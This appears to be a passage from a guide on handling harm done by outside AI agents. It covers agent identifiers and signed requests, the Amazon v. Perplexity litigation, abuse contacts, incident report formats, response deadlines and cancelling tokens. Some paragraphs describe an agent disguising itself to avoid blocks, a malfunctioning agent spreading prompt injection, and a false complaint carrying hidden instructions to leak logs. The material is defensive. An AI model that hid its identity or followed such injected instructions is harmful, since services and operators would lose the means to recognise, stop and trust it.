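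The list in step 3 leaves out the requested change. A signature that covers only the host name links the key to some request to the booking service at about that time, but someone who could alter the message might change Friday to Saturday without invalidating the signature. The 2024 standard also lets the sender sign the type of request, the page address and a digest of the content (a short code that changes if the content does). A service that wants its logs to count as evidence should require all three.

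A valid signature shows that the sender could use the private key matching a public key on a particular website. All 1,200 wrong changes could have valid signatures. Someone might have registered the website that morning under an invented name, which would leave the agent pseudonymous. The website's owner might never read messages, and a thief might be using the key. If the travel company signs for all 40 of its agents with one key, the service would need an instance identifier among the signed items to tell them apart.

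### User-agent strings, network addresses and access tokens

Services already have three simpler ways of recognising a visitor. A user-agent string is a line of text a program sends to identify itself, and the program can write anything there. An IP address shows where a connection came from, but an agent on a rented server can switch addresses in minutes, and an agent in somebody's browser shares an address with that person's household. An access token, or API token, is a secret that the service gives to a customer.

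| Signal | What the service learns | How it can mislead | What it is good for after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The name the program gives itself | Anyone can copy or change it | Sorting honest traffic |
| IP address | The network the request came from | Many users may share it, and an agent can change it | A short-term block and a lead for investigators |
| Access token | The account to which the service issued the token | Someone may have stolen or lent it, or opened the account under a false name | Grouping the actions and cutting off one account |
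| Signed request | The website whose key signed the request | A thief may hold the key, or the owner may be unknown | Linking requests to one keyholder, including across services |
| Signed request with an instance identifier | The keyholder and the session it named | The keyholder may have assigned or described it wrongly | Telling the operator which agent to stop |

A small service should probably begin with tokens. The booking service can issue them without waiting for anyone to adopt a standard, and it can require a verified company name and telephone number first. But Chan and colleagues point out that a token is meaningful only to the service that issued it. If the same agent is also damaging an airline's bookings, the two companies can't discover this by comparing tokens.

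### Amazon v. Perplexity

These signals don't help much if an agent's maker doesn't want websites to recognise it. That preference is at the centre of Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI start-up whose Comet browser includes an optional agent called the Assistant. The Assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. It takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

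Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon then told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to "transparently identify" its agents. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to the appeal court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that the customer had activated an agent is "at the core of the dispute". The string would have let Amazon block the agent, so Perplexity had a reason to leave it out. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

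Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and on a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

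The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Judge Smith reasoned that the federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. In his view, the customer accessed Amazon with the tool's help, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically right because users operate the tool.

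The court decided that Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity itself had accessed the store. It therefore did not decide that an agent may conceal what it is. The court left open other claims against Perplexity, including tort claims, and a case with evidence of closer control over the Assistant. It also said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

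Amazon has since relied on its contract with customers. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September, with a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions its customers had accepted. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials, though Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta declined.

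Amazon's block of Comet shows that a large company can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself. But Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, and the booking service may have nobody to do that work.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal court on a point that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, the judge trimmed the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 1 December 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims. The appeal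 court's reasoning depended on the browser running on the customer's own machine, so the outcome could differ for an agent that reaches Amazon by another route.

So far the case has not established a general duty for agents to announce themselves. If the booking service wants them to do so, it is safer to require it in the terms that customers accept. The service should also expect a court to treat the customer who sent the agent, rather than the agent's maker, as the person who accessed its system.

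### Admit, limit or refuse

The booking service could admit every agent on the same terms as a person. This requires no setup and excludes nobody, and it makes sense for searching hotels and reading prices, where a faulty agent does little damage. For reservation changes, it would leave the service exposed to another 1,200 mistakes in an hour.

A service could instead limit what agents can do without an identifier, for example by slowing them down, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Suppose the booking service allows ten changes per account per hour unless the customer supplies an identifier and a working contact. The agent in the example would have made ten wrong changes in its first hour. Few people alter more than ten reservations in an hour, so human customers would hardly notice the limit. The service also wouldn't have to work out which customers were agents.

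An operator can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. With 100 accounts, the agent could make 1,000 wrong changes an hour. The flood at RubyGems came from newly created accounts. So the service also needs a combined limit on all new accounts, or a rule that the guest must confirm each change.

Refusing all unidentified agents gives the most protection in theory, but a service has to recognise an agent before it can refuse it, and a ban gives operators a reason to pass their agents off as people. Chan and colleagues suggest using CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to detect bots, and asking anyone who fails for an ID. They acknowledge that software has become increasingly good at passing these tests. The tests will also stop some human customers.

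Chan and colleagues advise preserving access, but they also suggest that services could require IDs for large financial transactions and that a telephone company could require one before connecting an agent's calls. These positions are compatible if the requirement applies only to particular actions. The booking service could let an unidentified agent search freely, but limit the changes it can make and stop it from cancelling a 50-room group booking. Agents that identify themselves should get something in return, such as a higher limit. Operators will not identify their agents if doing so only gets them blocked, as Perplexity could expect from Amazon.

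### Should identifiers be compulsory?

One argument for requiring agents to carry IDs is that too few operators might adopt them voluntarily. An agent's ID is useful only if others recognise it, as Chan and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on infrastructure. The first operators to adopt IDs would bear the cost and gain little, while services have no reason to check for IDs that hardly any agent carries. A large service or a government could solve this by demanding IDs. A requirement may not be necessary, though, since HTTPS became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it.

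A requirement would also make it easier to hold careless operators to account, since they could no longer dismiss linked complaints as isolated glitches. The evidence for these benefits is thin, because Chan and colleagues offer hypothetical cases rather than a trial.

Requiring identifiers would have done little for Hugging Face in the 2026 incident, because an agent that breaks in with stolen credentials wouldn't present one. It might have helped more at RubyGems the same year, because the agents there registered accounts and uploaded packages through the ordinary public route. Requiring an ID at registration might have caught them or exposed their operator, provided that the operator's own systems attached the ID to everything leaving its network, since an agent that attaches its own ID can also leave it off. Compulsory identifiers would therefore work best when a cooperative operator's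 agent malfunctions, which is probably what the booking service is facing.

#### Privacy

An identifier can reveal a lot about someone even if it doesn't contain a name. Websites could compare their records of the same identifier and follow a user's agent from site to site, as they do with cookies. Chan and colleagues also worry that companies would push to attach more data, that hackers or governments could obtain a deployer's list of users, and that services would rank people and unfairly turn some away. Advertisers and political campaigns could try to influence a long-running agent once they could recognise it.

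A deployer could avoid some of this by leaving the user's legal identity with a trusted intermediary, and by giving each service a different identifier for the same agent while keeping the list that connects them. The booking service and the airline then couldn't track the agent jointly, but the deployer could still see that both were complaining about it. This protects users from websites, but not from the deployer or a government that demands the list.

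#### Small operators

People who run an openly available model on their own computer have no deployer to issue an ID. If services require one, these people may lose access or have to buy from a large company. Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing the certificates websites need for HTTPS, as a possible model, but leave the details to later work. An automatic service could remove most of the cost. But if it gives an ID to anybody who asks, the booking service can recognize an agent it dealt with yesterday and still not know whose agent it is. Checking names would fix this but bring back some of the expense and delay.

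#### Gatekeepers

Many websites rely on a network company such as Cloudflare to filter their traffic. If a few such companies keep the lists of acceptable agents, an operator left off one list could lose access to much of the web at once. The signing standard doesn't require this arrangement, because any service can fetch a public key and check a signature itself, but a small business will probably accept its supplier's defaults. Published criteria, an appeals process and a setting that lets each website overrule the list would each reduce this risk.

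A platform that decides which agents to admit may also compete with them. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and Perplexity has said that Amazon objects to outside agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon has a fair point that agents should be open about what they are, since a shop can hardly manage its risks if they disguise themselves. The worry about competition is also real, and a duty to identify agents would be easier to defend if platforms could not use it merely to shut out rivals.

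#### False confidence

The more people trust identifiers, the more damage a stolen or forged one can do. An attacker could send spam under another person's ID, and that person might lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. People can also lend their IDs, although the risk to their reputation may deter them. Even information supplied honestly goes out of date. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original system card.

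They propose regular audits, visible warnings when someone has compromised an ID, and a rule that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. The booking service can apply that rule with records it already has. Before it accuses the travel company, it can check whether the signed requests came through the company's usual account and network, and whether the company's own log shows the same changes at the same times.

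## Setting up an incident contact and promising response times

If the 1,200 wrong changes had valid signatures, the booking service could use them to find the travel company's website. The service's staff would then need an address or telephone number on that site, someone to read their report, and an estimate of how long to wait for a reply. Internet companies have taken complaints from strangers since the 1990s, and operators of agents can copy much of how those companies handle them.

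### Abuse mailboxes, security.txt and domain registrars

The simplest arrangement is a mailbox with a predictable name. *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions* (Crocker, 1997), also known as RFC 2142, lists such names. Complaints about "inappropriate public behaviour" go to "abuse" at the organisation's main domain, and questions about security go to "security". A service that knows an agent's domain can write to the agent's owner without looking up an address. The service doesn't have to be a customer, because Crocker meant these mailboxes to help "customers, providers and others" who have trouble with the organisation's internet service.

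An organisation has to make sure this mail reaches a suitable person. Crocker also suggests an automatic acknowledgement, though he warns that two automatic repliers can keep answering each other. He sets no time limit for a human reply.

Security.txt is a text file that an organisation places at a standard location on its website. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (RFC 9116) requires two entries, a contact (an e-mail address, telephone number or web page) and an expiry date. Foudil and Shafranovich recommend a date less than a year ahead and suggest that an outdated file may be worse than none, because a report could go to the wrong person.

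The file is meant for people who have found a security flaw. Foudil and Shafranovich advise against using it to respond to incidents, because an attacker who controls a website can change the file and receive the reports. This risk is serious when someone reports a break-in to the company that suffered it. It matters less to the booking service, which is complaining about the travel company's agent and has no particular reason to think anyone has broken into the company's website. If the agent might be following a hijacker's instructions, the booking service's staff should confirm the contact another way, such as by ringing the number on an old invoice.

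A service that has only an agent's network address can look up the address's owner in the regional internet registries, which publish contact details. If the agent runs on a rented server, the listed owner is usually the hosting company, which can pass the report on.

Domain registrars, the companies that sell domain names, have more detailed duties under their contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* explains the rules in force since 5 April 2024. A registrar must offer an e-mail address or web form that is easy to find from its home page and doesn't require a login. It must confirm each report, giving its own name, the domain and the date, so that the sender has proof of the report. It must also promptly stop or disrupt the use of a domain for phishing, malware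 or certain related abuses once it has "actionable evidence" of that use, meaning enough information to make a reasonable judgement.

Wrong hotel bookings are not on ICANN's list of abuses, and suspending the travel company's domain might not stop its agent. The rules are more useful to the booking service as a model, but their weakness is that they don't define "promptly" as a specific length of time. ICANN says cases differ too much for that. In its examples, a registrar suspends an obvious phishing site within two business days and deals with a compromised company website within three, though ICANN says neither period is a deadline. The agent in the booking example would make 57,600 wrong changes in 48 hours.

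Domain registrars must respond faster to public authorities than to other people who report abuse. ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2013) requires registrars to keep a separate e-mail address and telephone number for authorities and to monitor both at all hours. According to CircleID (2014), registrars had 24 hours to respond to authorities, while for everyone else "prompt" could mean a day, a week or a month. The 2024 rules did not change the arrangements for authorities. Copying this division for AI agents would be a mistake, because the affected service is often the first to notice the harm and the only one that can describe it.

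### What exists for agents

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, states that AI agents have no security reporting standard. It deals with agents that an attacker has compromised, where the organisation writing the report usually has access to the agent. An outside service complaining about somebody else's agent has much less information. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper on infrastructure for AI agents lists incident reporting, including reports from people and from other agents, as a research direction.

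Guidance on handling incidents also tends to leave out the outside service. CoSAI, an industry coalition, recommends channels for internal reports, user complaints and vendor alerts in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), but the booking service is not the travel company's employee, user or vendor. Raunak and Cihon (2026) distinguish attacks on an AI system from harm that the system causes in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for NIST's May workshop. NIST's recommendations for harm caused by AI systems were then only planned. The October practices, too, are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents.

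Individual vendors can take complaints even without a standard. Before relying on a vendor's form, the booking service should check that it can submit it without an account and that the form doesn't require something only the operator has, such as a link to the conversation in which the agent received its instructions.

The travel company can set up its own contact now. An ordinary web page is enough if it gives:

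- an address for reports, and a telephone number that somebody answers whenever the agents are running
- the agents it covers and the identifiers they send
- who answers, and what that person can stop without asking anyone else
- the promised response times, with the time zone and languages
- a second contact in case the first doesn't answer
- a date after which readers should no longer trust the page

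A service should be able to find this page from the agent's request, so the travel company could link to it from the key directory it uses for signatures. It could also add an entry to security.txt. Foudil and Shafranovich allow new fields and require readers to ignore any they don't support, so a line for agent incidents wouldn't interfere with existing uses. The file covers only the exact domain it came from, so agents on their own subdomain need their own file.

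The person who answers must also be allowed to act. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal department gives advice. For messages to outsiders, the legal department is accountable and the communications staff do the work. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the travel company's engineer might be ready to stop the agent but have to wait for a lawyer. The company could avoid this by deciding in advance that a temporary pause needs no consultation. CoSAI also recommends pre-approved message templates, which would let the engineer answer the booking service without waiting for the legal and communications departments.

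### What to put in a report, and in the reply

Suppose the wrong changes begin at 09:00, the booking service notices at 09:40 and it sends a report at 09:50. The report could look like this:

| Field | Booking example | Use to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The instance identifier and key fingerprint from the signed requests, or the account and source addresses if there was no signature | Finding the right one of its 40 agents |
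| Times | First wrong change at 09:00 UTC, latest at 09:49, still continuing | Searching its logs |
| Actions | Arrival dates moved by a day and double rooms replaced with singles, about 20 changes a minute | Recognising the fault |
| Evidence | Five complete requests and a list of about 1,000 reservation numbers | Comparing the complaint with its own records |
| Harm | Guests arriving tonight, and staff repairing each booking by hand | Deciding how urgent the case is |
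| Requested measure | Stop all changes at this service, keep the logs and send a list of every change made since 09:00 | Knowing what the service wants |
| Reporter's identity | A named employee, a number published on the service's website and an offer to post a code there | Checking that the report is genuine |

Even precise times may not match, because computers' clocks differ and messages between them can be delayed. Pustozerova and colleagues list this among the technical difficulties of reconstructing an agent's actions. The booking service should give times in UTC, the international standard time, and say if its clock might be wrong.

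The booking service should also send the operator only the evidence the operator needs. Reservation numbers are usually enough without guests' names. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens among the items to document, because investigators need to know which credentials an agent used. But anyone who reads a working token in an e-mail could use it, so the service should send only the token's last few characters or an internal reference number.

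Much of the other information on their list is available only to the operator, including messages between the agent and its user, the data the agent read or changed, and the chain of people and agents that handled the task. They also separate the tools an agent could have used from those it did use, and the freedom it had by design from the freedom it exercised during the incident. A harmed service can't provide this information and shouldn't have to. It should ask the operator to preserve it and use it later to explain what happened.

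The list of changes is worth requesting at once. If the booking service has found 1,000 wrong changes but the travel company's log shows 1,040, staff can look for the other 40 before those guests arrive.

A useful first reply gives a case number, what has been done and the time of the next update. For example, the travel company could write, "Case 4127. We received your report at 09:50 UTC and stopped the agent's access to your service at 10:05. We will write again by 11:00." The booking service can then check its log for changes after 10:05. If there are any, the travel company may have stopped the wrong agent, or a copy may still be running. If the travel company hasn't stopped the agent, it should say so and explain why.

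### False reports, unanswered mailboxes and the wrong recipient

A rival could complain about the travel company's agent just to get it switched off. The company can guard against this by asking for more proof when a reporter requests more drastic action.

To keep the agent away from the booking service, the travel company only needs to confirm that the request comes from that service. It could ring a number on the service's website or ask the service's staff to post a one-time code there. It doesn't have to work out who is right about the bookings, since the service may turn the agent away for any reason. If the reporter wants the agent stopped everywhere, the travel company should first look in its own logs for evidence that matches the report. Someone who took over the booking service's website could pass the identity check, but could only get the agent paused on that website.

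Foudil and Shafranovich warn that reports may be hostile or malformed. Pustozerova and colleagues add that when agents file or analyse reports, an attacker might exploit them to reveal information. For example, a false complaint about hotel bookings could contain hidden instructions to send the travel company's whole log to an outside address. Software that sorts reports should therefore have no access to logs or credentials. An attacker could also cause an incident to obtain confidential details from the explanation that follows, which is a reason to tell each service only about actions that affected it.

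A published address will also attract junk. Crocker expected standard mailbox names to make flooding easier, and Foudil and Shafranovich expect more reports that no human has reviewed. An automatic report can still be valuable, because the booking service's software could send one at 09:05 instead of waiting for staff to notice at 09:40. But the software should send one report and add updates under the same case number, rather than send 1,200 separate messages. The travel company can put verified senders first and group the other reports by agent, so that staff don't miss a real complaint during a flood of messages.

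Mailboxes often fail because, for example, the employee who read the mail has left. The travel company can detect such failures by having an outsider send a test report every week. It should give at least two people access to the mailbox and forward urgent reports to a telephone. If nobody responds to a verified report within ten minutes, software could suspend the agent's access to the service that sent the report.

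Sometimes an incident contact reaches the model vendor but not the operator. The vendor may refuse to name its customer, but it can forward the report. The booking service should ask whether the vendor has found the customer's account, when it forwarded the report, and what it will do if the customer doesn't reply. The service can help the vendor find the account by quoting any unusual text the agent wrote, such as a note to a hotel, since the vendor's log may contain the same words.

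### Five clocks

Besides the time an operator takes to acknowledge a report, stop the agent and explain what happened, a service might want to measure how long it takes to detect the harm and to identify the operator:

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Booking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent first causes harm | Someone recognises the problem | 40 minutes, 09:00 to 09:40 |
| Acknowledgement | The report arrives | A person confirms that they are handling it | 8 minutes, 09:50 to 09:58 |
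| Stop | The report arrives | The last harmful action takes place | 15 minutes, 09:50 to 10:05 |
| Identification | The agent first causes harm | The service knows who the operator is | 45 minutes, when staff check the signature at 09:45 |
| Full account | The report arrives | The operator explains the cause, the extent and the repairs | 4 days |

The travel company could truthfully advertise that it stopped the agent in 15 minutes, even though the agent had made 1,300 wrong changes over 65 minutes. The company isn't responsible for all of that time, since the booking service took ten minutes to send its report after noticing the problem. But an operator with good monitoring might have noticed before the booking service did. Publishing the detection time alongside the stop time would show how long the company took to learn of the problem.

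The clocks can stop in a different order from the one in the table. The operator of an identified agent may be known before anyone sends a report. If the agent is unidentified, it may stop without anyone ever learning who operated it. At Hugging Face, the intrusion ended a week before the company learned the operator's name.

An automatic reply shouldn't count as acknowledging a report. The affected service's log should determine when the agent stopped, since an operator may believe it has stopped an agent when a copy is still running. A full account usually takes days and an early one may be wrong, so the travel company could promise a first version after two days, with the known facts and open questions, and a final version later. Statutory deadlines for telling authorities apply separately from these promises.

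### What each minute of delay costs

The agent in the example makes 20 wrong changes a minute, and each takes an employee three minutes to repair. Every minute of delay therefore creates 60 minutes of work.

| Time until the agent stops | Wrong changes | Repair work |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 300 | 15 hours |
| 1 hour | 1,200 | 60 hours |
| 8 hours, roughly one night | 9,600 | 480 hours |
| 24 hours | 28,800 | 1,440 hours |

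The table can start from any moment. If it starts when the report arrives, it leaves out the damage done before then. Ten employees working eight hours a day would need 18 working days to complete 1,440 hours of work, and many of the guests would have arrived at their hotels long before staff reached their bookings.

The calculation assumes that the agent works at a steady rate, changes a different reservation each time and leaves staff to repair every one by hand. The last assumption matters most, because a booking service that keeps the previous version of each reservation might be able to restore all 28,800 in one operation. Chan and colleagues call this a rollback and point out that it is useful even if few other organisations adopt it. Staff would still have to look for guests who had since changed a booking themselves, because restoring the old version would erase their changes.

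The booking service can also reduce the damage without the operator's help. Under the limit of ten changes per account per hour discussed earlier, an agent with one account could make at most 240 wrong changes in a day, which would take 12 hours to repair. An unrestricted agent causes 15 hours of repair work in 15 minutes. A service without such a limit should probably introduce one before it spends months negotiating a faster response from operators.

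Some harm happens too fast for an incident contact to stop. An agent with the right permissions could delete a customer database in seconds, and even a contact who responded immediately could only help with the recovery.

### Illustrative severity tiers

Requiring every operator to stop its agent within 15 minutes of any complaint would waste a lot of effort on trivial cases. The tiers below are illustrative and don't come from a law or standard. An operator and a service could agree on other figures.

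| Tier | Example | A person replies within | The agent stops within | Full account within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger to people, or loss that nobody can reverse | An agent cancels hospital appointments | 5 minutes | 10 minutes, before any investigation | 3 days |
| 2. Harm that grows and takes work to repair | An agent makes 20 wrong hotel changes a minute | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 days |
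| 3. Nuisance with little lasting effect | An agent checks hotel prices far more often than it needs to | 4 hours | 1 day | 2 weeks |
| 4. Harm that has already ended | An agent read personal records last month | 1 day | Already stopped, with a check for copies within 1 day | 2 weeks |

The first two tiers are stricter than Microsoft's one-hour limit for containing the most severe incidents. At the booking service, taking an hour instead of 15 minutes adds 45 hours of repair work. A tier 4 report doesn't require waking anyone, but it can still be serious because the people whose records the agent read may need a warning.

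Someone has to choose the tier before the facts are clear. CoSAI suggests sorting incidents by severity, how far they spread, the organisation's regulatory exposure and the effect on customers. An operator that gave most weight to the last two might treat the booking incident as minor because none of its own customers had complained. Harm to outsiders should therefore count separately. It would be sensible for the affected service to propose the tier and the operator to follow it at first. The operator could lower it later if it gave a written reason.

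### Making a promise enforceable

If the travel company promises its customers that it will stop a faulty agent within 15 minutes, the booking service usually can't enforce that promise because it isn't a party to the contract. A customer could claim a breach but might have lost nothing, while the booking service has 1,300 reservations to repair.

Some legal systems make an exception when a contract is clearly meant to benefit an outsider. The travel company could use this exception by stating in its contract that any service its agents use may enforce the time limit, but few companies will volunteer for liability to strangers. The booking service's own terms of access are a more practical place for the time limit, provided the operator itself accepts them. If only a traveller has accepted them, they may not bind the operator.

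A third organisation can also enforce a promise that victims can't. According to ICANN's *Registrant Rights & Remedies* (2026), its compliance staff enforce the specific requirements in ICANN's agreements. When they ask how a registrar handled abuse, the registrar has to explain why its actions were prompt in the circumstances. A model vendor or an online marketplace for agents could similarly require operators to keep a working contact. It could also take complaints about operators that don't answer, and suspend them if necessary. This would not compensate the booking service, but it would give operators a reason to respond.

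It is also better to count the response time from when a report with the agreed fields arrives, and to give the operator five minutes to name any missing fields. If the count starts only when the operator has a "valid" report, the travel company could spend three hours deciding whether the report is valid and still claim to have met a 15-minute limit.

Missing the limit should also have a consequence. Suppose the travel company stops its agent 150 minutes late, and the delay causes 3,000 more wrong changes. If repairing them takes 150 hours and the booking service pays €30 an hour for the work, the delay costs €4,500, so a contract could set the payment at €30 for each late minute. A sum based on a realistic estimate is easier to defend in court than a very large one meant to frighten the operator. The service could also suspend the operator's access until it passes a test, which costs less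 to enforce than a claim for money.

Such a test should resemble a real incident. The two companies could run a harmless agent on a copy of the booking system, send a report on a Sunday night without warning the person on duty, and measure the time until the agent's last request. CoSAI recommends exercises in which staff talk through an invented incident. These can reveal that nobody knows who may switch off the agent, but not that the number on the web page is out of date.

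Operators could also publish their response times, with separate figures for acknowledging a report, stopping the agent and providing the full account. If an operator stops nine agents in five minutes each and the tenth after a day, its median is five minutes, so readers also need the slowest case and the share of reports that met the time limit. The figures must include reports that are still open, or an operator could improve its record by never answering the difficult ones.

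### Small operators and hasty stops

Short response deadlines are expensive for small operators. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, even without holidays or illness. A student who runs one agent can't pay for that, and neither can most small companies. If services required everyone to respond within 15 minutes, they might end up with only large operators.

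A small operator can avoid some of this cost by running its agent only when somebody is available to stop it. Several operators could share an answering service if its staff have the power to suspend each operator's agents. Software can also act on a verified request to keep an agent away from one service, so nobody has to be woken.

The deadline could also depend on how quickly the agent can do damage. Suppose the booking service is willing to risk 300 wrong changes after it sends a report. An agent that makes 20 changes a minute must then stop within 15 minutes, but one limited to one change a minute has five hours. A small operator could accept a lower speed limit in return for a longer deadline, while a large company that wants its agents to work fast would have to pay people to watch them. This only works for harm that builds up gradually. An agent that can wire a company's entire balance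 abroad in one transaction needs other safeguards, however slowly it works.

A short deadline may also push operators to stop agents that are doing nothing wrong, or to stop them at a bad moment. For example, an agent moving 50 guests to another hotel might have cancelled the old rooms but not yet booked the new ones. Stopping it then would leave the guests with nowhere to stay.

Registrars face a similar problem. In one of ICANN's examples, somebody uses a subdomain of a car dealer's website for phishing, apparently without the company's knowledge. Suspending the domain would also cut off the company's e-mail and all its franchisees' websites, so the registrar asks the company to remove the phishing page by a certain date. ICANN expects registrars to weigh the scope and intensity of the harm against such collateral damage. But the phishing continues until the company acts, and more people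 can be harmed in the meantime.

For agents, the first measure can often be narrower than a complete shutdown. The travel company could stop new changes at the booking service, let staff finish or reverse the group's move, and keep the agent working elsewhere while it investigates. If the report turns out to be wrong, the agent has lost perhaps an hour of work at one service. Contracts should allow for such mistakes. An operator that must pay for every late stop and also compensate customers for every unnecessary one is likely to delay while it works out which would cost less. Customers could agree in advance that a short pause after a verified report is not a breach, and a reporter who repeatedly sends false complaints could lose the right to an immediate pause.

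## Stopping an agent that is still acting

The booking service can act before the travel company answers its report. It controls its own website and the access tokens it has issued, so it can block the agent within minutes of noticing the wrong changes. To stop the agent anywhere else, the service needs help from the operator, the model vendor or the hosting company. The table lists the options in the order a service can usually reach them.

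| Measure | Who can order it | How fast it works | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block or rate limit | The affected service | Seconds to minutes | The agent itself, its work at other services, and changes already in the service's queue |
| Cancelling a credential | The service that issued it, or the operator that holds it | Seconds, or until an access token expires | The agent, with any other credentials it has |
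| Halting the process | The operator | Minutes, if someone is on duty | Sub-agents and scheduled jobs that run separately |
| Suspending the model account | The model vendor | Probably hours, because it has to find the account | The operator's software, including scripts the agent has already written |
| Cutting off the machine | The hosting company, or the operator as its customer | Minutes for the operator, probably hours or days after a stranger's complaint | Anything on other machines |

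The times for vendors and hosting companies are rough estimates because each company handles complaints differently. The order can also change. If the booking service has only a network address, it may reach the hosting company first.

### Blocking the agent at one service

In the timeline used earlier, the booking service noticed the problem at 09:40 and the travel company stopped its agent at 10:05, after 1,300 wrong changes. If the service's staff had blocked the agent's account at 09:42, there would have been 840. They could have blocked only reservation changes, so that the travel company's customers could still look up their bookings. If they weren't sure the changes were wrong, they could have limited the account to one change a minute, which would have cut the rate of wrong changes by 95% while they investigated.

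A block protects only the service that imposes it. In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues describe an agent that continually recommends media and products to one user and works across search engines, discussion forums and other services. It begins to malfunction, either by chance or because of a prompt injection, and the user doesn't notice. The agent posts spam, overloads some services, sends others requests they can't process, and tries prompt injection on other agents. A forum can end the spam on its own pages by cancelling the agent's token and blocking its address, but the agent can still go to a forum it has never used, where nobody has a reason to refuse it.

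The services in this scenario therefore also report the agent's ID to its deployer. They could contact the user instead, but some people run many agents in the background and rarely check on them. This is why Chan and colleagues see IDs as a useful backup, though they are unsure how much damage such an agent would do. The booking service should still send its report even if its own block has worked, because the same agent may be changing flights at an airline that hasn't noticed yet.

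### Cancelling a token

Many services give software access through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use an account without knowing its password. The program, called the client, typically receives two tokens. It sends the access token with every request and uses the refresh token, which lasts longer, to get a new access token when the old one expires.

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, also known as RFC 7009, describe how a client cancels a token:

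1. The client sends the token over an encrypted connection to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens. It also sends its own credentials.
2. The server checks that it issued the token to this client, and refuses the request if it didn't.
3. The server invalidates the token immediately. Depending on its policy, it may also invalidate related tokens.
4. The server confirms with a status code.

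In the booking example, the travel company is the client and would send this request. The booking service doesn't need to, because it runs the authorization server and can invalidate tokens itself. The server returns the same status code for a token that was never valid as for one it has revoked, so the travel company would get a confirmation even if it had mistyped the token. Because the code doesn't prove that the agent has lost its access, the booking service should check its log for further changes.

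A server that follows RFC 7009 must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but for access tokens this is only a recommendation. The difference comes from how access tokens work. Some are reference numbers that the service looks up on each request, so it can end access by deleting the entry. Others contain the permissions and expiry time themselves, so a server can accept them without asking the authorization server. This saves a lookup, but the server may not learn that a token has been cancelled. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that an access token can therefore remain valid after the client's refresh token has been cancelled.

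Suppose the booking service issues self-contained access tokens that last 60 minutes. The agent gets a new one at 09:42, and a moment later staff cancel its refresh token and do nothing else. In this worst case, the agent can make 1,200 more wrong changes before its access token expires at 10:42 and it can't get another. If staff cancelled the refresh token at a random moment, the access token would have 30 minutes left on average, enough for 600 changes.

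If an agent makes 20 changes a minute, five-minute access tokens would limit the damage to 100 changes, although the agent would have to fetch a new token 12 times an hour. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), written by a group of online identity specialists, recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes. Members of the group have seen working systems where agents' tokens last four months. At the same rate, such a token could cover about 3.5 million changes.

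A service can also make its servers check each self-contained token against a list of cancelled ones. It has to set up this list before an incident, and updates take time to reach every server. If an agent's 20 changes a minute are spread evenly across eight servers, and two of them receive the update three minutes late, 15 more changes get through. Blocking the account where all requests enter the system may be simpler.

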